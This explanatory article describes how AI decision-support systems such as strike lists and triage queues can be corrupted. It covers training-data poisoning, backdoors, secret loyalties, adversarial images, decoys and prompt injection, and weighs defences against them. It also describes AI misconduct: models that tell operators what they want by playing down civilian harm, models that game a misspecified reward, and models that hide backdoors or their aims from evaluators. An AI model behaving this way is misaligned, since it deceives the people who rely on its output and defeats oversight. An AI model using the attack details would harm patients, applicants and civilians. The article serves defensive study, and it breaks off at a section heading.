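# Protecting AI Decision Support from Manipulation with Signed Models, Audit Logs and Human Approval

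## What are AI decision-support systems, and what does it mean to corrupt one?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse information and to recommend or rank options for a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to rank targets and summarise intelligence, hospitals to sort patients, and public agencies to score applications. The person relies on what the software shows, so an adversary who can alter its output can steer the decision without contacting that person. The usual proposals for preventing this are cryptographic signatures on the model, hardware that can prove what software it is running, audit logs, and a requirement for human approval.

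An AI decision-support system informs a decision that a person makes. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) distinguish decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a swarm of drones. The military uses they list include mapping enemy forces, choosing artillery targets and forecasting whether a plan will succeed. Autonomous weapons fall outside the definition. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's paper, defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems designed to find, select and attack targets with no human supervising in real time. Fully automated civilian decisions are also excluded, such as when software refuses a benefit claim and sends the letter without a caseworker seeing it first. If the same software only moves the claim down a caseworker's list, it is decision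 support because the caseworker still decides the claim.

In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making it is less clear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military uses, that these systems structure the choice before a human sees it. If software picks ten sites out of four hundred, an officer can reject any of the ten but is not prompted to consider the other 390. They call the presumption that such software preserves human judgment merely because it does not use force flawed, and note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software.

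### Present use

The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. It combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. A second official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Both officials were promoting the system, and the total is not a measure of how much Maven contributed to any one strike, but it gives a sense of how quickly people have to check such software's recommendations.

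In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Some of what those users consult comes from a commercial language model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran campaign. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision-support systems, according to Bresnick and Probasco (2026) in *The Data Is the Target*.

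Hospitals have used decision support for longer, and about seven in ten US hospitals reported some form of predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the risk that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It then recommends an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and explains the recommendation in plain language. The nurse may accept or override it. After the system was introduced, the share of patients whom nurses placed in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Some of the authors work for Danaher Diagnostics, a company with an interest in such tools, and a before-and-after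 comparison cannot show that the software caused the whole shift. Still, the sorting of patients changed a good deal even though nurses kept full authority throughout.

### Two examples

Two invented systems will illustrate the attacks and safeguards. In the first, the strike list, software analyzes satellite images, intercepted messages and written reports and ranks ten sites for attack. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm, much as in the case Rosen and Anderson-Samways discuss. An officer approves or rejects each strike. In the second, the triage queue, a hospital system ranks waiting patients by urgency and a clinician confirms the ranking.

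### Seven points of attack

An adversary could act at seven points between when a developer starts to train the model behind the strike list and when an investigator reads the record of a strike.

1. Training data. The developer feeds the model images and text, and from these the model learns what a missile launcher or a field hospital looks like. Data poisoning means planting material here so that the model learns something the attacker wants. That may be a plain falsehood, or it may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain pattern on a roof.

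2. Model weights. Training produces a large file of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think crude edits to this file fairly easy to catch, because the model's performance drops sharply against earlier saved copies. They worry more about a swap, in which the adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one.

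3. Deployment. Staff copy the weights to a server, load them and connect them to other software. An adversary can make the server load an outdated version, or change the standing instructions that the software passes to the model. A saved model file can also carry malicious code that runs when someone opens it, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns in guidance that it issued with agencies from seven other countries. And where a contractor runs the model, the contractor can serve a different one from the one it promised, which is model substitution.

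4. Live inputs. New images and intercepts arrive every hour. An enemy can park decoy vehicles in a field, broadcast false messages, or alter an image so slightly that an analyst would see no difference while the model classifies it differently.

5. Stored documents. To rank a site the model consults files that the organisation already holds: earlier reports, maps, lists of protected buildings. Someone who can edit those files can change a fact in them. If the model is a language model, that person can also attempt prompt injection, placing text in a document that the model then treats as an instruction, for instance to leave one site out of the ranking.

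6. The displayed answer. The ranking travels from the model to the officer's screen through ordinary software. An adversary inside that software can reorder the sites or lower the estimate of civilian harm, even when the model has got everything right.

7. The log. The system records what the model received, what it answered and who approved. Altering this record does not change a strike that has already happened. It can hide any of the other six attacks, though, or make it look as if the officer ignored a warning.

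The triage queue can be corrupted at the same seven points. A false blood-pressure reading is a corrupted live input, and an out-of-date allergy note in the patient's file is a stored document that somebody could have changed on purpose.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides attacks on machine learning more coarsely, into those at the training stage and those at the deployment stage. Its catalogue covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves ordinary break-ins to older catalogues. Tampering with the screen or the log would mostly count as an ordinary break-in. A reordered list misleads the officer in the same way whether the adversary reached the model or the display. But the distinction matters when choosing a safeguard, because a check on the weights can catch a swapped model but not a decoy in a field.

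### Attack, error or misaligned aims

Suppose the site at the top of the strike list turns out to be a clinic. One possible cause is an attack on the system's integrity, meaning that somebody altered its model, data, software or outputs without authority. They may have edited the stored list of protected buildings or poisoned the training images.

A wrong recommendation may also be a failure of accuracy with no adversary involved. The satellite photograph may have been three years old, or the model may have been trained on data from few clinics of that kind. NIST leaves such failures out of its catalogue of attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists low-quality and biased data among the risks of buying AI but labels the problem "not an intentional attack".

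Or the model may have learned aims that differ from its operators', which is an alignment failure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that was mistakenly rewarded in training for easily confirmed targets, so it ranks them above more important ones. They also describe models that give operators the answers they want, for instance by playing down civilian harm when an honest estimate would complicate the mission. In these cases, the developer trained, approved and shipped the model, and nobody tampered with it.

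The officer sees the same screen each time, but the cause of the error determines which remedies could work. Comparing the running model with the approved one can expose tampering, but not an old photograph or a badly chosen reward, since either can produce a wrong result even when the running model is exactly the one the developer approved.

Decoys and secret loyalties blur these categories. NIST counts any deliberate interference that makes a model serve the adversary's objective as an integrity violation, and that includes misleading inputs such as a plywood missile launcher. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, so the plywood launcher would not violate it, because the launcher modifies nothing and the camera accurately records what is in the field. Under either definition, checking files will not detect a decoy. In what Banerjee and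 Aarne call a secret loyalty, an attacker trains a model to pursue the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. This attack on integrity produces a misaligned model, and an operator who found such a model might struggle to tell whether somebody had put the aim there or training had produced it by accident.

### Who might attack

States can reach more of the seven points than other attackers can, and a capable state could attempt all of them given time. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely attackers, with large budgets, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and the means to recruit staff inside a target. An enemy in the field also controls much of what the sensors detect. The risk of exposure restrains states, because exposure damages diplomatic relations and may provoke retaliation.

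Insiders can corrupt a system without breaking in. Developers usually shape a model's final behaviour with private datasets that employees can access but outsiders mostly cannot. An engineer may also be able to replace the weights, and a system administrator at the headquarters or hospital may control the server, the display and the log together. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. The prospect of prosecution deters some insiders, but those who can also edit the log have less reason to fear it.

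Suppliers can corrupt any part of the system they provide. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists these parts as data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, which together cover most of the path from training the model to displaying its output. A supplier may be hostile, but it is probably more often a victim that unknowingly passes on a compromise, or a business that quietly substitutes a cheaper model.

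There is less evidence about criminals. Banerjee and Aarne leave them off their list of leading threats because they think ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. This reasoning seems sound for attacks on the most advanced general-purpose models, which are the attacks they have in mind. It applies less well to a system that scores loan or benefit applications, where a fraudster only needs to mislead the model about one application and has an obvious reason to try.

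Attackers with small budgets can also tamper with public training data. According to guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners (NSA, 2025), some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address on the list controls what the next developer downloads from it. Buying enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. Banerjee and Aarne therefore expect terrorist groups to try such crude poisoning, though no outsider can be sure that the planted material will survive the developer's filters.

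### The safeguards in plain terms

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Changing a single number in a model's weights likewise gives the file a different hash, so anyone who knows the correct hash can detect the change.

An adversary who replaces a file may also replace its published hash. Digital signatures address this. The person who approves a file uses a secret key to produce a code for it, and anyone with the matching public key can check who approved the file and whether it has changed since. The NSA recommends signing original datasets and having each person who revises the data sign the revision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that such checks only compare a file with what its source published, so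 if a developer unknowingly signs a poisoned model, the signature will still be valid.

Attestation extends the idea from files to machines by providing signed evidence about what a computer has loaded or is running, which someone elsewhere can check. Typically, a protected part of the hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the result. The officer's headquarters could then confirm that a server had loaded the approved model.

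A tamper-evident log is built so that later changes to its entries can be detected. In a common design, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing one creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next. An unaltered log can still be incomplete if nobody recorded an event.

Human confirmation requires a person to approve a recommendation before it takes effect. It is the only one of these safeguards that can catch an old photograph as well as a swapped model, because the officer or clinician judges the recommendation itself. To catch either, the person needs the time, information and inclination to disagree. Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that people under operational pressure will have any of the three. They warn in particular of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag.

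## How can an adversary corrupt a model before it is put to use?

An adversary can corrupt a model before anyone uses it by poisoning its training data or tampering with the finished weights. Data poisoning is better studied, and outsiders can do it because developers gather much of their training text from the public web.

### How planted examples become a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers match the examples in its training data, whether those examples are genuine or planted. Suppose the developer of the strike list trains an image model on 50,000 labelled satellite photographs, and an adversary has slipped in 200 pictures of ammunition depots with pale stripes across the roof, each labelled as farm storage. The weights have room for both patterns, so the model learns to associate fences, blast walls and truck tracks with "depot" from the genuine pictures, and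 stripes with "farm storage" from the planted ones.

The stripes are the trigger. Hardly any genuine photograph contains them, so the model scores as well as a clean one when the developer tests it on ordinary pictures. Later the enemy paints stripes on a real depot. The model classes the depot as harmless, the site falls out of the top ten, and the officer never sees an entry to approve or reject. On a clean model the stripes would have no such learned meaning. (Deceiving a clean model with false live data or prompt injection is a separate kind of attack.)

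Language models can acquire backdoors in much the same way. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the same sort of text follows a rare phrase in enough training documents, the model learns to produce that sort of text after the phrase.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models harder to poison, since they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250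 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

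The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as the older work assumed, the attack would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. If a constant number of documents is enough, a bigger training set gives the attacker more places to plant them without raising the number needed.

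The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

An attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for text posted in public comment sections, using simulated comments. Comments appeared on 3.4% of web pages in a large crawl. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the developers' filters. The combined rate is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly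 190,000 pages. Automated commenting could reach that number, though the estimate overstates the attacker's access by treating every comment section as open.

Better filters make poisoning harder but don't prevent it. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker then needs a thousand times as many documents, or 250,000, but for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens that is still only about 0.00029% of the data.

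### From gibberish to harmful actions

Producing gibberish is much simpler than giving subtly bad advice. Staff would immediately notice a strike list full of random words. To hide a depot, the model has to recognise the site, rank it plausibly low and give a plausible reason. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that the 250-document result does not show that so few documents could install a complex policy in a leading model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

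Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled part of this gap. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. Three stages of clean training followed. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained the trigger. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary tasks. Its average score on general benchmarks was 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean model.

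The trigger in that experiment was any file path that contained a certain company's name. Such a path can turn up in ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't need to insert anything once the system is running. The backdoor also responded to paths that had never appeared in training. For the strike list, the equivalent trigger might be the name of a province. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a technical note might, succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for those that imitated a conversation with the agent. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the more effective documents.

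The harder behaviour required far more poisoned documents than producing gibberish did. In this experiment, a 0.1% share was roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run, Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string as the trigger, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the figure of 250 to every backdoor. But success rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, and the models that armed forces and hospitals use are much larger than 4 billion parameters.

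Even this behaviour was a fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned web text can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation. They suggest checking each of an agent's commands before it runs, which works regardless of the trigger. That defence suits a decision-support system less well, because the system's harmful output may be only a list that ranks a depot forty-third.

### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

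Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model generally worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker through a systematic ideological bias, a triggered backdoor or a secret loyalty. Researchers have demonstrated sabotage and all three kinds of subversion in some form, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Sabotage is the easiest to demonstrate and to notice. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ the relative rise in perplexity, the results fit

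Δ ≈ C·εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. If training responded smoothly to poison, a would generally be 2, because a clean model sits at the bottom of a valley of error and a small push along a valley floor costs little. Halving the poison would then remove three quarters of the damage. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers. They explain this with a model in which rare examples carry much of what there is to learn. There the exponent falls below 2, so small doses do more harm than the smooth account predicts. In any case a saboteur has to poison a larger share of the data than a backdoor needs, and the damage shows on ordinary tests.

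Ideological bias is a constant lean, such as sympathy for one government. Graf and colleagues produced a commercial version by planting text that favoured one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The raw models shifted clearly towards the favoured company. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the shift remained in a model of 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one of 709 million. This runs against the trend Hu and colleagues found, so larger models are not more vulnerable to every kind of poison. Banerjee and Aarne regard bias as the least worrying form of subversion because evaluators can find it by asking about the same subject many times. However, evaluators have to think of the subject first, and they could easily overlook a lean against applicants from one district.

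Triggered backdoors have appeared outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a single security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories that the developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then used for training. The researcher had no access to the company, but the text allowed users to get past the model's safety restrictions.

A full secret loyalty, which needs no trigger, is still hypothetical as an attack. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the ability, though they expected it to come soon. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version by fine-tuning models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their models encouraged a user towards extreme acts when the user already had extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician.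 The model had to judge whether the conversation met these conditions, rather than detect a fixed phrase.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met both conditions, but in at most 1% when a different politician stood to benefit. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 training conversations to make it this selective, while a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase reached full strength in the same kind of model after fewer than 900 examples. Such a loyalty resembles subtle bad advice more closely than anything yet planted through web text does, and the amount of training data it required suggests that an attacker would want access to the developer's own training process.

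### Insiders and suppliers

An insider can plant text with less risk that the filters will remove it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet the private datasets used in later training less strictly than text from the web. An employee may also be able to read the filtering software and write examples that pass it.

Reading the private data may not reveal the attack either. Banerjee and Aarne describe a technique called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past a language model used as a filter even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another technique, inductive backdoors, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. The model learns both by generalising from individually harmless examples.

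A supplier can do all of this before handing over the finished weights. Many organisations start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and have no record of how the supplier trained it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in the weights of such a model when it is used as an agent. An ordinary cue in the model's surroundings triggers a hidden call to another piece of software, while the reply on the user's screen stays the same. A clinician reading a hospital's triage queue would see nothing wrong in the answer, whatever the hidden call had done.

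### Can testing find a backdoor?

Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a test happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 300 years to try them all. The trigger also doesn't have to be a strange phrase.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave helpfully or harmfully depending on context, such as the year stated in the prompt. The harmful behaviour survived standard safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses this experiment as its starting point. Lamerton and Roger recount that training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, the result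 concerns how long a backdoor lasts, not how likely anyone is to plant one.

There is also a mathematical argument that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any applicant's loan approved by changing the last few digits of the amount requested. The paper's theorem has two versions, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

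If the bank can only query the model, the firm can plant such a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The firm adds a component that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in the fine detail of the input. If the component finds one, the model gives the firm's answer; otherwise it gives the original model's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, so the proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure. Even after seeing some doctored applications, the bank could not produce a new one.

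The other version holds even if the bank has the complete weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are too hard to solve in practice. It covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not extend it to large language models.

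They also looked for ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training does not reliably work, because a signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the firm's alterations are, and too much noise spoils the model for honest applicants.

The theorem gives more power to a dishonest supplier than to someone who plants documents on the web. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training run takes labelled examples and produces a model that can tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can do the same run and get a model with the same ability. Poisoning can therefore install only trigger rules that a defender could also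 feasibly learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the list, attackers installed it with 86 to 94% accuracy and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions, both sides did no better than chance.

The defender in this proof already has labelled examples of the trigger, and obtaining those is usually the hard part. Kaneko tried to produce them with an existing search tool. The tool worked for triggers that required up to eight strings to be present together, but mostly failed with ten. It also had to be given the backdoor's output. It is fair to assume the defender knows this output when it is a fixed insult or command, but less so when the backdoor makes the model underrate a depot.

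Methods that examine a model's internals can often catch backdoors that questioning misses, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected models of the *Sleeper Agents* kind with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It is not yet known whether probes would also catch deceptive models trained against prompts meant to expose them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds the subject area of a trigger. When tested on a copy of a *Sleeper Agents* model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method ranked phrases about deployment highest. None of them activated the backdoor, so an auditor would know where to look but would still have to find the trigger.

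Real buyers often know less than the defenders in these experiments. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, which tests detection under more realistic conditions. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison and does not know whether the model is poisoned.

A customer who can access a model only through a supplier's service cannot use methods that need the weights and has to rely on questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger tried five questioning techniques on their disloyal models, and none revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician it served. Even then, the best technique succeeded in only 17% of attempts. Questioning may also become less informative as models improve because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, a model capable of scheming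 could hide its aims from evaluators.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how concerning 100 training conversations from each dataset were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of three did, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation. A developer can run this check before training begins, but a hospital or military headquarters that buys the finished model usually cannot, because the supplier keeps the data.

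## How can an adversary mislead a sound model while it is in use?

A model with no backdoor and unaltered weights still depends on its input data, and its answer must reach a person. An adversary who cannot alter the model can give it false sensor data, make small changes to its input images, plant text in the documents it processes, or tamper with the software around it.

### False sensor data and decoys

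An image model learns to recognise a missile launcher from above by features such as its outline, shadow and the tracks behind it. A plywood launcher of the right size can have all of these, so it may fool a model that works exactly as trained. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, points out that an enemy who alters the scene in this way doesn't need to break into a computer.

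Decoys can also hide real targets. If four plywood launchers enter the top ten of the strike list, they push out four real sites, so the enemy benefits even if the officer rejects all four decoys.

A second type of sensor makes deception harder. Plywood gives off no engine heat and reflects radar differently from steel, so software that compares several sensors could assign the site lower confidence. The enemy would then have to add a heater and some sheet metal. The model is unlikely to flag a decoy by itself because, as the National Academies explain, AI models cannot reliably detect inputs unlike anything in their training data.

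An adversary can also falsify data on its way from the sensor to the model. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, simulated this with video from cameras inside patients. They gave four general-purpose models 100 short clips and asked them, for example, whether a clip showed bleeding or whether a surgical sponge was still in the abdomen. They then overlaid on the video a small box that reported a false finding, worded like a status line from the equipment.

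With the box visible throughout, average accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. False reports misled the models both when they described a finding that was absent and when they denied one that was present. Qwen correctly judged 70% of clips without bleeding, but only 3% once the box falsely reported bleeding.

The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. The false report made these observations less accurate too. GPT-o4-mini-high judged the flow correctly in 73% of normal tests and 37% of attacked ones. A surgeon who read the model's explanation might therefore find observations that seemed to support the wrong verdict.

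Less conspicuous versions of the box still misled some models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a surgical team watching the screen is not a sufficient safeguard. But they did not test whether surgeons would notice the box. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and most tasks had only ten clips, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the drop.

### Small changes to images

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Suppose, to simplify, that a classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight and adds up the results:

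S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier answers "launcher" if its score, S, is above zero. For a photograph of a real launcher with a million pixels, S is 40. Each pixel has a positive or negative weight of about 0.0001 in size. An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative weight, each by one brightness level out of 256. Each change lowers S by about 0.0001, so together they lower it by about 100, to about −60. The classifier no longer recognises the launcher, though an analyst would see no difference in the photograph.

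Random noise of the same strength would typically move S by only about 0.1, because its effects mostly cancel out. A model can therefore work well with a dirty lens and still fail when someone deliberately alters the image. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but near any one photograph they behave enough like it for the same approach to work.

Carrying out such an attack in the field is harder. The attacker in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, analyses the network's parameters. An enemy would not normally have a military model's parameters unless the developer had started from an open-weight model. The enemy also has to paint a pattern on the launcher instead of editing the photograph, and the pattern has to work from different heights and angles and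 in changing light. Researchers have managed this with simpler objects. The National Academies cite an experiment in which an image classifier labelled an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

An attacker may need to change very little of an input. In one test in the surgical study, Zhang and colleagues put the false status line in only the last frame of each clip. A 30-second clip has about 750 frames, so the text was visible for a twenty-fifth of a second. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy still fell from 65% to 39%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80% to 73%. This is not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the models read words instead of reacting to meaningless pixel changes. Several questions also asked what was visible at the end of the clip, which made the last frame more important.

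*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry proposal for securing AI agents, notes that no known defence against adversarial examples comes with a security guarantee, more than twenty years after the first attacks on machine learning were published.

### Prompt injection and planted documents

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to score applications. Its software joins the office's instructions and the applicant's letter into one text, and every token of that text can influence what the model predicts next. If the letter contains a sentence telling the model to give a high score, the model receives it in the same form as the office's own instructions.

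David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, such as the one for a name, and the database runs it. Developers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the contents of a field as a command. A language model has no such separation. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train the model to give priority to its operator's instructions, but both methods only make the model less likely to obey the wrong text.

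David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The article recommends limiting what a model can do after it reads text from outsiders, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. These limits help most with agents that can send emails or delete files. A benefits office can block its model from doing either, but the model must still be able to score applications, since that is its purpose.

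The harmful text can also be in the organisation's own files. Many systems search a document store for passages that seem relevant to a question and add the best matches to the model's prompt. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists places where an instruction can hide, including invisible characters, white space, metadata and images. The system must first retrieve the planted passage, a step that many experiments skipped by giving the passage directly to the model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) identifies retrieval as the bottleneck and presents the first tests of the whole path from planted text to the model's answer. The passage is more likely to be retrieved if the attacker can guess the question, for instance because it will name a particular site.

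Planted text can mislead a model without looking like an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) counts planted content as an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. For example, a supplier's brochure may state the price of a product, but it has no authority to change the buyer's rules for choosing one. The paper's benchmark has 90 cases in which planted content interferes with a decision that the user asked for. This content may change the model's view of the rules, the available options or the current state of affairs. The attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average without a defence and 15.4% with a defence that restricted the agent's tools. The restriction made little difference because the agent generally still used the expected tools, but with false values.

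*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested text planted in industrial documents and also found that false values were the most effective content. The tasks included customs classification, procurement and deciding when a machine needs maintenance. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Attempts to falsify a value succeeded 74% of the time in procurement and 97% in maintenance. These rates are not directly comparable with the 17.0% because the models and tasks differed. But both sets of tests resemble decision support more closely than the usual experiment, in which an attacker hijacks an agent to do something unrelated.

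### Planted text in medicine

In a clinical system, an adversary might plant a sentence in a patient's record. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that planted text can either instruct the model or persuade it, for instance by claiming that experts agree on a certain treatment.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested both approaches in simulated conversations with patients, using three small commercial models and twelve scenarios. In some scenarios, the added text adapted a harmful suggestion to the patient's situation, while in others it cited invented guidelines or research reviews. The models recommended the unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. The harmful recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked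 conversations when the patient later asked for follow-up advice.

Claude 3 Haiku refused all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient, but the other two models recommended it every time. The 94.4% figure probably overstates the danger from planted documents, because Lee and colleagues added their text to the patient's own messages. Models generally have more reason to follow a user's message than a passage in a file.

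However, a model can be more likely to accept a false claim when the file containing it looks official. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 language models on false medical statements. The models accepted errors in realistic hospital discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations. The study used 3.4 million prompts, according to a summary by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. For the triage queue, this suggests that one false line in the hospital's own records could do more harm than the same claim on a public website.

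### Defences against attackers who adapt

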